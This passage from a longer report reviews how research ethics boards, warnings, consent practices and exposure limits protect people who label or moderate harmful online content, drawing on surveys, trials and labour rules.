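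Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the Common Rule, so that publishing such a dataset would count the same as analysing it. They also want boards to review related studies together, to stop one team from splitting up its own work. This would be hard in machine learning, where researchers often think of their questions after they have the data.

### What "exempt" means

"Exempt" research on human subjects can skip the fuller forms of review, but somebody still has to confirm that a study qualifies. One route to exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance and respond in speech or writing. The study must also either keep records that don't readily identify people, or collect answers whose disclosure wouldn't threaten things like their job or reputation. These last conditions concern privacy, so whether toxic text is too upsetting depends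 on how a board applies the word "benign".

Researchers can't declare their own work exempt. The IRB or an official named by the institution decides, and researchers who skip this step break the rules even if the board would have agreed with them. The process can seem circular, since a team has to submit its study to learn that the study needs no full review. Kaushik and colleagues compare this to a court, which decides whether it has jurisdiction but needs the facts from the person bringing the case. The requirement is also practical, because people who are keen to start collecting data are poorly placed to judge whether the work is harmless.

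Boards can also give a faster, "expedited" review to studies with no more than minimal risk, meaning that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or a routine psychological test. Shmueli and colleagues think that labelling harmful content may exceed this limit. As early as 2000, the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, described arranging stress-relieving activities for people who annotated broadcast news, after reports of intense irritation and nightmares about the task.

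The word "exempt" can also be confusing when researchers report it. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's IRB considered building crowdsourced language datasets, including experiments on how to collect the data, exempt from its oversight. Kaushik and colleagues consider experiments that compare crowdworkers' performance under different conditions to be clearly research on human subjects. These positions are compatible if the board meant that the experiments belonged in the exempt category, but not if it meant that they involved no human subjects. Either way, a ruling about ordinary language tasks shouldn't reassure a team that plans to show people graphic abuse.

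### How often researchers report a review

Four surveys of published work give some idea of how often researchers mention ethics review or support for annotators. Shmueli and colleagues checked papers from three leading language-technology conferences, and Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, checked papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The other two surveys examine datasets of harmful language. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) covers hate speech in 36 languages, and *Toxic language detection* (Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni, 2023) covers Arabic.

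| Survey | What it covered | Reported ethics review or exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Shmueli and colleagues | 703 crowdsourcing papers, 2015 to 2020 | 14 (2%) |
| Hawkins and Mittelstadt | 143 crowdsourcing papers at NeurIPS, 2018 to 2021 | 15 (10%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 135 hate-speech datasets, up to early 2025 | 14 papers (about 10%) |
| Bensalem and colleagues | 54 Arabic toxic-language datasets, 2015 to 2023 | Not among the survey's criteria |

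The 10% for hate speech is approximate because some papers introduced more than one dataset. Another 27 papers discussed ethics, often the need to anonymise users, without reporting whether a board had reviewed the work. Only nine discussed the wellbeing of annotators, participants or researchers. The Arabic survey found even less discussion of support, with two of the 54 works mentioning emotional support and five stating that annotators were paid.

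Wang and colleagues point out that a project may have been reviewed even if its paper doesn't mention it, and some projects didn't need review. But some papers probably don't mention review because researchers misunderstood when it was required. Shmueli and colleagues quote the claim that "paid labeling does not require IRB approval" from Carnegie Mellon University teaching material for students. They reply that neither paying people nor leaving the results unpublished determines whether those people are human subjects.

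Conferences have tried to improve reporting with checklists. In 2021, NeurIPS began asking authors who used crowdworkers or human subjects to state the hourly wage and to describe any risks to participants, with links to IRB approvals. The share of crowdsourcing papers that disclosed payment rose from 12% in 2020 to 54% in 2021, while the share that disclosed ethics review rose only from 18% to 19%. Unlike the question about pay, the question about risks and IRB approvals included the words "if applicable", so authors who believe that annotators aren't human subjects can easily decide that it doesn't apply to them.

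Other venues have different requirements. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, introduced a code of ethics in 2021 that mentions annotators explicitly and under which authors should assess and report the need for ethical approval. Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that disclosures at ICLR became only slightly more common afterwards. The publisher Springer requires a statement that names the committee and explains any exemption. According to Bensalem and colleagues, the Association for Computational Linguistics uses a checklist to ask whether annotators were paid and whether they were told about risks such as offensive content. The question about risks may be more useful to annotators than one about IRBs, because authors have to answer it even if no board was involved.

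### Three projects, three kinds of review

Companies can set up their own ethics committees. DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee reviewed the 2021 toxicity study by Welbl and colleagues before it began. The annotators decided how much time to spend on the task and could use the company's wellbeing resources. Most of them still said at least once that the task had affected them more than similar work, so toxic text can affect annotators even when a review ensures that someone asks about their wellbeing.

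Anthropic's process in 2022 was looser. Ganguli and colleagues describe "informal, internal ethical review processes" in which they read earlier research, consulted industry experts, tried the red-teaming themselves and kept revising the task. They also asked some red-teamers about their sexual orientation and disabilities, and surveyed the reviewers' moods. At a university, those questions would probably have qualified the project as human-subjects research.

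In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna and colleagues, a team led from the University of California, Los Angeles, say that they went to an IRB because of "potential mental health risks", and that the board classed the study as exempt. The exemption is defensible despite those risks, because the annotators spent about 25 to 28 minutes on the task, received warnings beforehand and had a guide to mental health resources. It would be much harder to defend for six months of full-time labelling.

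On paper, the annotators in these projects had fairly similar protections. The main difference is whether anyone outside the research team could have objected before the work began. The UCLA team had an independent board, and DeepMind had a committee, though it was inside the company that wanted the results. At Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues describe a review that they largely did themselves. They still took considerable care, so an informal review isn't necessarily careless. But if a deadline had conflicted with the workers' welfare, the researchers themselves would have decided which came first.

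### Beyond American universities

More than 80 countries have processes similar to IRB review, according to Hawkins and Mittelstadt. Many modelled their rules on the American ones, and Shmueli and colleagues describe the Common Rule as a de facto standard in places including India, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. Countries still differ in how they apply and enforce their rules. Those that copied the American definitions may also have copied the uncertainty about whether annotators are covered.

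Annotators often live in a different country from the researchers. Shmueli and colleagues argue that researchers should consider the ethics of a task even if the annotators' country has no system of review. The Common Rule requires extra safeguards for vulnerable people, including those who are economically disadvantaged. A review board could use this requirement to question whether someone who badly needs the money is really free to refuse a disturbing task.

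That question was worth asking about Sama's workers in Kenya, who would have lost a large bonus by moving to milder material. But OpenAI was buying labels for a filter, and such a commercial contract would normally fall outside the Common Rule. Most of the heaviest exposure probably happens in similar projects, because companies need labels continuously and in large numbers.

### What a review can change

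When a board does have authority, it can require informed consent, a right to stop without losing pay, limits on what each person sees, and access to support. It can also make researchers estimate the exposure before they recruit anyone. These powers are useful, but there is little evidence about how well boards use them for annotators. None of these studies compared distress in projects with and without a review. Boards also depend on what researchers tell them, and a vendor's managers may not allow the breaks that researchers promised.

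AI companies could do more to protect annotators by basing their own ethics reviews on exposure to harmful content. A company could require a committee's approval whenever it expects one person to view more than a set number of harmful items, even if nobody plans to publish the results. The committee would need members who don't depend on the project's success, the power to stop the work, and a way to hear directly from annotators after the work starts. Extending the Common Rule to all annotators would be clumsier, because it would send thousands of harmless grammar-labelling tasks to university boards and still miss most commercial work.

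## Do warnings and consent forms protect workers?

A warning does little to reduce the effect of harmful content on people who go on to view it. It may protect workers by helping them turn the work down, but only if it describes what they will see and they can afford to refuse. Many warnings to crowdworkers are vague, and some workers who stop halfway lose their pay.

### Warnings don't make the content less upsetting

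To test warnings, psychologists have run experiments in which two groups see distressing material and only one is warned first. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled the results of 12 reports. The effect sizes below come from Life in Mind's page of the same title, which summarises the 2022 preprint, and the study counts come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*.

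| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning (*d*) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before viewing | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after viewing | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoidance of the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |

An effect of 0.43 means that the average person who got a warning was more anxious before seeing the material than about two thirds of those who didn't. The warnings did little or nothing to reduce distress afterwards, since the interval excludes a benefit larger than a tenth of a standard deviation.

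Most of the samples included trauma survivors, so the lack of benefit isn't simply due to testing people without trauma. But The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings* points out that most of the experiments lasted one session and measured immediate reactions, mainly in Western countries. A safety annotator may see thousands of items over several months, and these experiments can't show how warnings affect people over that time.

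Repeated warnings could make the work more distressing. *A nervous wait* found in experiments that Instagram's sensitive-content screens made people more anxious, whether or not they also saw the images underneath. One clear warning before a task is therefore probably better than a warning before every item, unless workers can skip items.

Simister (2024), in *Beyond the blur*, did reduce distress by adding instructions to the screens. People who were told to distract themselves or think about the image differently were less upset by the negative images that followed. But Victoria Bridgland said in *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* (Dolan, 2025) that recent attempts to improve warnings had had "no success". Even if Simister's result holds up, annotators would find it hard to distract themselves from an image they have to examine closely to label.

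### Do warnings help people say no?

In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material. But the published meta-analysis found mixed evidence on avoidance. Warnings either made no difference or, in some circumstances, made people more likely to look. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (2022), 80% to 85% of participants wanted to uncover a screened image or chose to do so.

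A newer study followed 261 people aged 17 to 25 for a week of ordinary social media use. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) reports that nearly 90% of those who saw a warning still viewed the content. This probably means they looked at least once, because Dolan reports that about 11% avoided it every time and just over a third looked every time. The most common reason for looking was curiosity.

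Participants with symptoms of PTSD, anxiety or depression were no more likely than others to avoid the content. This is worrying because warnings protect best when the people most at risk act on them. But fewer than half of the participants saw any warnings, so only about 14 always avoided the content, and the study could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

These results don't fully apply to paid work. Someone can satisfy their curiosity about a blurred picture in a second, but few people would label 500 violent posts out of curiosity. On the other hand, workers lose income if they turn down a task, which gives them a reason to continue that social media users don't have.

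The research on screens that cover sensitive images is more useful for deciding what a warning should contain. Simister found that people uncovered images least often when the screen described what was underneath, and most often when it gave no such information. In two experiments in *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024), brief descriptions caused no extra anxiety, but detailed ones did. A task notice should therefore name the content in a few plain words and give any fuller description only to people who ask for it.

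### How task designers decide what to disclose

Task designers usually write the warnings that workers depend on. For *Locating Risk*, Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 of these designers. Sixteen worked in industry and seven at universities, and most had designed tasks involving hate speech.

The designers had no common way of estimating harm. One assumed that crowdworkers had already seen similar content online. Another reviewed items with colleagues and agreed on how bad the content could be. A third checked whether the share of negative items was high enough to need a warning.

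Their warnings varied just as much. Some thought an honest task description was enough, others mentioned "sensitive or controversial material" without saying what it was, and a few named the content or the feelings it might cause. Some became more careful only after complaints, including one from a worker who said a task had given him PTSD.

Little would have happened to a designer who left out the warning. One designer said there would be "no consequences" for breaking the company's own guidelines. Review boards had classed all the academic designers' projects as exempt. One company had a department that checked every task before launch, but this seemed unusual.

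Many designers worried that warnings would shrink the pool of workers and slow the project. Others feared that warnings would bias workers' judgments. People who are told they will be looking for discrimination in job adverts may find more of it than they would have otherwise. One designer avoided the filter on Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, that selects people willing to view harmful content, because the study needed people who were sensitive to it.

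The argument that warnings bias answers is weak for most safety annotation. Annotators have to read rules that define hate speech before labelling any, so a warning that mentions it is unlikely to change their answers. The argument is stronger for studies of spontaneous reactions, but even for these, Prolific requires researchers to disclose the type of content beforehand, though they can withhold the study's purpose until the end.

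Some designers thought warnings improved the data. One noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly. That is only one person's impression, but it suggests that a designer who leaves out a warning to avoid losing workers may get careless work.

Designers also tend not to hear from workers who leave a task early because it is too upsetting. One designer pointed out that the platform asked for feedback only at the end of a task, so these workers never saw the form. Another designer made a feedback request pop up when someone tried to leave.

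### What workers and designers asked for

Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, then held separate one-hour design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three staff from two crowdsourcing platforms. Participants proposed ideas and criticised mock-ups. The mock-ups' warnings ranged from a general "sensitive" label to examples with a severity scale, and the workers' options ranged from no opt-out to filters for particular kinds of content.

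Workers generally wanted clear, specific warnings and the freedom to stop. They disagreed about filters. Three preferred to judge each task by its warning because a filter might leave them with too little work, but another wanted to block whole categories. Designers tended to worry about filters, and one predicted that most workers would turn them on. Several liked the idea of software that suggests warnings, provided they could edit them.

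An executive at one platform proposed telling workers the odds of seeing something harmful, such as 1 in 100. This is a good idea, because a warning like "may contain violence" could describe one item in a thousand or half the batch. The same executive suggested letting people swap a harmful question for five harmless ones at the same pay. That is a poor bargain for someone who needs the money, because they would have to do much more work to earn it.

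Most of the workers and designers came through referrals, so the sessions are better evidence of what people might want than of how many want it. A larger survey, reported in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), found less enthusiasm for specific warnings. It had about 150 usable responses from American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. As their first choice, 43.4% picked general warnings, 30.9% specific warnings, and 23.7% mental health resources. Huang and colleagues sensibly recommend giving both kinds of warning.

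### What makes consent real in paid work

A signed consent form shows that a worker agreed, but they may have known little about what they would see or been unable to afford to refuse. Five conditions make the agreement more meaningful.

Workers need a specific description of the content, covering its type, format, amount and severity. A vendor that has to keep its client's name secret can still give job applicants this description.

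Workers should be offered samples of the mildest and worst items before a task, because people don't always know their limits in advance. One worker in the design sessions realized only after a task had shown them a violent fight that they never wanted to watch people get hurt. Looking at the worst sample should be optional because it may upset someone, but seeing one bad item before the task is better than discovering a limit after seeing fifty.

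One designer in the interviews told workers that leaving early wouldn't count against them, but they would still lose their pay. On a two-hour task at $15 an hour, someone who stopped after 90 minutes would lose $22.50, and the longer they had worked, the more they would lose by stopping. Several workers in the design sessions wanted partial payment, and one designer said that unfinished work would still be useful.

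Workers can refuse harmful content without losing the day's income if they can switch to a harmless task at the same pay rate. Sama's annotators in Kenya risked losing a bonus if they refused.

Workers should be able to stop without a penalty to their ratings. Crowdsourcing clients often accept only workers with very high approval rates. At a 98% threshold, a worker with 100 tasks can have no more than two rejected, so even a small risk that stopping will count as a rejection is a reason to keep going.

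Higher pay for disturbing work is fair, but it doesn't make consent freer. Several workers suggested $30 to $50 an hour, while one reported earning $12.50. A designer proposed that platforms charge 2% to 5% more, which would add at most 63 cents to an hourly wage of $12.50. Another worried that a large premium would attract people who should avoid the work, and a third suggested not advertising the premium, which would mean asking people to agree without knowing the terms. Paying people for the time they work before stopping avoids this problem, because they earn the same for those hours whether or not they continue.

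### What the platforms provide

A platform's tools affect how easily a designer can meet these conditions, and Prolific's are among the most developed. Its *How do I run a study with sensitive or disturbing content?* tells researchers to choose a warning type, add keywords that name the content, and show the study only to people who have said they are willing to see harmful material. The filter question doesn't mention sexual content, so researchers must disclose that separately. For AI-written material, they must also label tasks by type and severity and let people skip any task without penalty. Prolific may pause a study that lacks a warning.

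Prolific's *Sensitive or disturbing study content* tells workers that giving up their place in a study because of its warning won't harm their account. It doesn't mention payment for time already spent, which matters most to someone who discovers disturbing content halfway through.

Amazon Mechanical Turk required tasks with adult content to carry a fixed warning phrase in the title and restricted them to workers who had agreed to see such content. The phrase was the same for mild nudity as for anything more explicit. The site closed on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), so research on its workers describes a platform that no longer exists. Some commercial services, such as DataAnnotation and Surge AI, restrict access through employment or identity checks but publish little about how they warn workers.

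It is hard to tell how well Prolific's tools work. *Balancing participant wellbeing as AI research evolves* (Boldog, 2024) reports an average wellbeing score of 22.93 for people in sensitive studies and 23.64 for participants in general, a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations. The company takes the stable scores as a sign that its protections are working, but it had no comparison group without those protections. People with lower wellbeing may also be more likely to take part in sensitive studies.

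### Rewriting a vague notice

Qian and colleagues describe a composite case, based on documented harms, in which a worker opens a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations". The notice says only that workers will read online chats and label their emotional tone. The chats turn out to be messages to a suicide crisis line, and the worker, who has PTSD, can't sleep for days.

With invented figures, an adequate notice might read:

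> **Labeling emotions in messages to a suicide crisis line.** You will read 60 messages and choose the main emotion in each. This takes about an hour and pays $20. About 20 of the messages mention suicide or self-harm, and about 3 describe an injury or suicide attempt in detail. There are no pictures. Before you decide, you can open one of the mildest messages and one of the most graphic. You can skip any message or stop at any time. We will pay you at the same hourly rate for the time you have spent, and your rating won't change. You can instead label product reviews for an hour at the same pay. You can find support services for your country here, and contact someone outside our team here.

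The notice doesn't mention which emotions the researchers expect, so it shouldn't bias the labels. To estimate the counts, the designer would have to read a random sample of the messages first. This exposes the designer to more of the content, but it also gives them a better idea of what they are asking other people to do.

### Whose judgment goes missing?

When workers can refuse, the people who stay may judge the content differently from those who leave. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 23.7% of workers said that questions about offensive content made them abandon tasks. Another result was that 20.4% said they answered such questions untruthfully, so forcing reluctant people to stay doesn't guarantee honest judgments. The questions were about workers' general habits, so the results don't show how many left any particular labelling project.

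*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that annotators were slightly more likely than others to see hate in posts about their own group. The difference was much larger for transgender annotators. If they left a project because of transphobic posts, the remaining annotators would probably label too few of those posts as hateful.

Annotators' attitudes, as well as their identity, can affect how they label content. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) found that politics, personality and sexist attitudes affected how 109 annotators labelled misogyny. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) studied 43 annotators and found that the odds of calling a text sexist were about a fifth as high for those with strongly hostile views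 of feminist demands as for those with moderate views. Gender had no reliable effect after correction for multiple tests. A project could therefore keep a balance of men and women and still lose the people who object most to sexism.

Losing a few annotators can leave a group's view out of the labels for many posts. Suppose a set of posts attacks a group that includes 20 of the 100 annotators, and three randomly chosen annotators label each post. About 49% of the posts would get at least one label from a member of the group. If 10 of those 20 annotators opted out and nobody replaced them, the share would fall to about 30%.

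A designer who knows which groups the departing workers belonged to can recruit replacements from the same groups. Those groups may be difficult to identify, because 41.5% of the workers Huang and colleagues surveyed said they answered questions about gender untruthfully, and 52% said the same about age. Some projects instead look for affected people from the start. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) gives the example of screening for annotators who have direct experience of online harassment. These annotators have the most useful knowledge but may also be harmed the most by the work, so such a project has a particular duty to let them stop without losing pay.

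None of these studies of annotators' identities and attitudes measured how opting out changed a dataset. A project could measure this with little extra work by having everyone label ten mild but ambiguous posts, then showing them the full warning and letting them choose whether to continue. If the people who left had marked more of the ten posts as hateful than the people who stayed, the remaining labels would likely lean toward "not hateful".

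## How much exposure is too much?

Nobody knows how much harmful content a person can safely view. Researchers and unions have proposed daily limits such as one hour, three hours, 10 videos or 50 memes, but they based these on judgment rather than tests of when people become ill. Most of the limits spread exposure over more time without reducing the total. No binding rule appears to set a numerical limit.

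Exposure can mean the total amount a person views over a project, the hours they spend viewing each day, or the time they go without a break. The share of items that are harmful (density) and how bad those items are (severity) also matter. A rule can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, if a vendor cuts moderators' viewing time to three hours a day but keeps the same daily quota, the moderators will probably take fewer breaks.

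### Where the three-hour limit comes from

Researchers credit the three-hour limit to guidance that Vidgen and colleagues published in 2019 with a paper on detecting online abuse. The paper's passage on researchers' wellbeing doesn't give a number of hours and refers readers to a checklist in an online appendix.

The number goes back at least to Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues' *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection* (2021). Three interns spent 18 weeks reviewing machine-written hate speech paired with replies to it. Following an "adapted version" of the 2019 guidelines, they worked "no more than 2/3 hours per day" (two or three) and took regular breaks. They also met the researchers every week to raise any problems. The study measured aspects of the text, such as how much editing it needed, but not the interns' health.

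Three years later, *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) gave the limit as three hours and called such precautions "enough to safeguard the annotators' mental health". That assurance has no good basis. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reported that nobody had studied how frequent exposure to hate speech affects annotators. Vidgen also co-wrote *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (2022), which recommends limiting exposure but sets no number of hours. It suggests, for example, that engineers build their software with dummy text and bring in the real data only when they train the model.

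Limiting exposure to three hours a day is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't make the work safe. In Gauthier and colleagues' survey, international moderators averaged three hours a day on distressing material, and about a quarter of them scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD.

### Limits on items, breaks and severity

Some university projects measure exposure in items instead of hours. For *HateMM* (2023), four undergraduates labelled hateful and harmless videos, with a limit of 10 a day. For *STEMTOX* (2025), annotators received 50 memes and had a 15-minute wellbeing session each day.

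An item limit gives little indication of working hours. The annotators for *BanglaMemeX* (2026) also labelled about 40 to 50 memes a day, but this took them six to seven hours, including breaks. They worked for 45 to 50 minutes at a time, then took a compulsory break of 10 to 15 minutes away from the memes. The researchers chose the daily limit after annotators in a trial phase said that above that number they became less attentive and struggled to recognise sarcasm and offensiveness. This limit has more evidence behind it than most, but the evidence is about label quality rather than harm to annotators. It could still help to persuade a client who cares mainly about the data.

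*HateBuffer* (2025) cites a standard recommendation of a 7.5-minute break after 50 minutes of review, and says researchers still need to find the best timing. It also isn't clear what people should do during the break. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) suggested encouraging moderators to do as little as possible, after a study in which uplifting material did more harm than good.

UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, which contains the 2025 protocols, proposes the strictest limit. Moderators would view "egregious" content for no more than one hour a day and five hours a week, and quotas for it would be abolished. The union federation surveyed 206 moderators, interviewed more than 40 workers and looked at other jobs that involve trauma. It says the limit mirrors good practice in emergency response, but none of its examples from those other jobs is an hourly limit. They are measures like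 debriefing, rotation out of child abuse units and a break from targets after a traumatic call.

The American moderators in Gauthier's study spent 4.7 hours a day on distressing material. Under the one-hour limit, their employers would need nearly five people to view what one person views now if all of that material counted as egregious.

| Limit | Who set it | Whom it covers | Basis | What it controls |
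|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three hours a day | Fanton and colleagues | Three interns | Adapted from the 2019 guidance | Daily hours |
| 10 videos a day | *HateMM* | Four students | Precaution | Daily items |
| 50 memes a day | *STEMTOX* | The project's annotators | Precaution | Daily items |
| Blocks of 45 to 50 minutes | *BanglaMemeX* | The project's annotators | Preventing fatigue | Unbroken time |
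| At most 30% high-scoring passages | Welbl and colleagues | DeepMind's annotators on one study | Precaution | Density |
| One hour a day of egregious content | UNI Global Union | Nobody, unless an employer or a law adopts it | Survey, interviews and other professions | Daily hours of severe content |

None of these rules limits how much harmful content a person views over a whole project. Severity is also hard to regulate. *HateBuffer* notes that commercial moderators often prefer a few severe cases to many mildly offensive ones, which take more time and mental effort.

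### What a survey of police investigators found

Some police investigators view far more abuse material than others, so researchers can check whether viewing more goes with worse health. *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 500 investigators, forensic examiners and others in American criminal justice who had viewed this material at work. In a typical month, about 17% viewed at least 10,000 still images and 12% viewed at least 5,000 videos.

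Most measures of exposure were unrelated to symptoms, including how many days a month people viewed the material and how many years they had worked on such cases. There were two exceptions. People who viewed the most videos had slightly more depression and anxiety (β = 0.10), although the paper's abstract says the amount viewed made no difference. People who often saw violence beyond the sexual assault itself had slightly more post-traumatic stress (β = 0.09).

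These associations are weak. A β of 0.10 means that a difference of one standard deviation in exposure went with a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in symptoms. The result for violence was the only significant one among 36 comparisons of content types with health. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in that many comparisons.

Working conditions had stronger associations with health. Negative numbers in the first two columns mean fewer symptoms.

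| Working condition or habit | Depression and anxiety (β) | Post-traumatic stress (β) | Wellbeing (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More control over assigned work | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| More respect for people who do this work | −0.19 | −0.23 | 0.20 |
| Officer wellness programme | −0.21 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
| Daily chance to debrief with colleagues | −0.16 | −0.18 | 0.16 |
| Ample time off | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.22 |
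| Learning more often how cases ended | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| Taking breaks from the material | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.09 | 0.17 |
| Rotations or time limits | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |

The evidence in the last row is too weak to conclude that time limits don't work, because only 21 of the 500 people worked somewhere that had rotations or time limits. With so few, the survey could easily have missed a benefit of up to about 0.4 standard deviations. It also recorded days a month, not hours a day, so it can't show whether three hours a day is better than six.

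The survey doesn't show that the supports improved anyone's health either. After adjustment for other factors, eating sugary snacks while viewing the material was linked to more depression and anxiety (0.15) about as strongly as having a wellness programme was linked to less (−0.16). People probably snack because they feel bad, and people who feel bad may also judge their agency as less respectful. Mood is less likely to explain the link with wellness programmes, because whether an agency has one doesn't depend on how anyone feels. But agencies that have one may be better employers in other ways.

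Surveys of moderators, by contrast, found more distress among people with daily exposure. The results may differ because the police sample left out people who had quit. Mitchell and colleagues also caution that civilian moderators may lack some of what makes police resilient.

In the UK, police analysts have to go through every seized file that isn't already in a national database, so a daily limit would make the job longer without reducing the amount somebody has to view. In *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts*, Strickland, Kloess and Larkin (2023) interviewed seven of these analysts, who had done the work for nine years on average. The analysts described a lasting distrust of other people. One saw a toddler falling from a climbing frame but held back from catching him, afraid of how touching someone else's child would look. If such changes build up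 over years, moving people to other work would probably help more than shortening their day.

### What a cap and a shorter day do to a project

In the earlier worked example, 30 annotators made 150,000 judgments, 60,000 of them on harmful items, in about 83 hours each.

Suppose the team now decides that no more than 30% of the items people see should be harmful, instead of 40%. It still needs labels for all the harmful items, so it has to add harmless ones:

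60,000 ÷ 0.30 = 200,000 judgments

The work would increase by a third, which at $15 an hour would raise total wages from $37,500 to $50,000. Each annotator would work about 111 hours and still view 2,000 harmful items.

| Per annotator | Eight-hour day, no cap | Three-hour day, no cap | Three-hour day, 30% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items per hour | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| Harmful items per full day | 192 | 72 | 54 |
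| Working days | About 10 | About 28 | About 37 |
| Total harmful items | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The shorter day reduces daily exposure much more than the cap does, and it adds nothing to the wage bill. But it stretches a two-week job to nearly six weeks, or more than seven with the cap. The slower schedule may give people time to recover each day, but it may also keep the material on their minds for longer, and there is no evidence on which effect is larger.

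UNI's rule could increase density. To keep egregious content to one hour a day, a vendor would probably collect it in a separate queue, where nearly every item would be bad. Software or another person would have to sort the items first.

A smaller team is easier to support, but each member has to view more harmful content. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) describes a hate-speech dataset whose organisers kept the team to 20 annotators, partly so that they could train and look after everyone properly.

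### How pay and quotas undermine limits

A limit on hours doesn't control how much people view in that time. A moderator in Tunisia told UNI Global Union that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year, and that people had to watch at double or triple speed to keep up. At triple speed, a person with a one-hour limit could view three hours of footage.

Pay per item gives people a similar reason to rush. If an annotator earns 25 cents an item and labels 60 an hour, a ten-minute break costs them $2.50. Speed bonuses can also encourage rushing, and some moderators told UNI that these made up as much as half of their pay.

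A client can discourage rushing by setting a minimum time. For *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022), annotators judged whether videos contained religious hate speech and earned 35 cents for a page of five. The researchers disqualified anyone who finished a page in less than five minutes. This also capped pay at $4.20 an hour, so a worker who needed more money had to work longer.

Workers paid by the hour don't lose money when they slow down. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) describes a project that hired four temporary workers to label potentially toxic text for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks, at $15 an hour. The workers also discussed difficult cases with the researchers in group sessions. Hourly pay works less well if the employer keeps a quota, because a worker who takes breaks may miss it and lose the job.

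Shortening the day also cuts the income of workers paid by the hour. Three hours at $15 comes to $45, and someone who needs a full day's income may spend the afternoon labelling abuse for another client. Limits are much more likely to work if the employer fills the remaining hours with harmless tasks at the same rate. Two moderators told UNI that their software let them switch off egregious content, but that when they did, they received few or no tasks and no pay for that time.

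Rotation also has to include the people who are best at the job. Another moderator described a team leader who gave all the sexually explicit content to one worker because the leader thought that person handled it best.

### Are there any binding rules?

The most important new rule is the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), a treaty from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. ILO members adopted it in June by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the treaty covers data labelling and content moderation arranged through digital platforms.

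The Convention has no article on working hours or exposure to harmful content. It requires governments to take measures to prevent occupational diseases and injuries, taking account of the need to assess risks. A government could use this duty to justify an exposure limit, but it is not required to set one.

Workers would also have the right to leave a situation that they reasonably believe poses an "imminent and serious danger" to their life or health, without suffering undue consequences. This right might help someone who has a panic attack while labelling, but it is poorly suited to harm that builds up over months, when no single item poses an imminent danger.

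The rules on pay also leave gaps. Platforms would have to pay what they owe on time and in full, but the Convention guarantees the minimum wage only to employees. Governments only have to consider extending it to other workers. The Convention also doesn't ban pay per item.

The treaty comes into force 12 months after two countries have ratified it, so it can't take effect before June 2027, and it will bind only countries that ratify. The United States voted against it. It is also unclear how far the treaty covers salaried staff in a vendor's office, because its definition of a platform depends on whether the company uses automated decision-making to organise the work. Negotiators ran out of time to finish a non-binding recommendation that could have given more detailed guidance.

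For now, workers probably have the best chance of getting an enforceable limit through a contract or collective agreement. Context's *'Bosses see us as machines'* reports that exposure limits are among the first demands of the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, which launched in Nairobi in 2025.

### The missing trial

No published study appears to have randomly assigned content workers to different hours, or tested whether harm rises sharply beyond some number of hours or items. A large vendor could run such a trial with moderators who already spend about five hours a day on harmful content. It could randomly assign them to continue, cut down to three hours, or cut down to one, so nobody's exposure would increase. Everyone would spend the rest of the day on harmless work at the same pay, and their quotas would fall in proportion to their hours of exposure.

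Researchers would assess symptoms before the change and again after three, six and twelve months, using interviewers who didn't know which group each person was in. They would also need to follow people who quit. The trial would need at least three groups to show whether the benefit levels off, because comparing two would show only whether less exposure is better or worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two groups, it would need about 175 people in each, plus extra for dropouts.

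In that design, people with shorter hours would also view less harmful content in total, so the trial couldn't show whether daily hours or total exposure mattered. A second experiment could separate the two by giving every annotator the same 2,000 harmful items, with some labelling for eight hours a day over two weeks and others for three hours a day over nearly six weeks.

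## Do blurring, greyscale and resilience training help?

Blurring and greyscale probably give little protection against disturbing images, at least in a short session. Blur that people can adjust for each image may help slightly. Resilience training is unproven, because the main study had no comparison group. The most promising measure is a guided exercise using the computer game Tetris. It reduced intrusive memories in trials with health workers and accident survivors, but those trials didn't test it on content workers.

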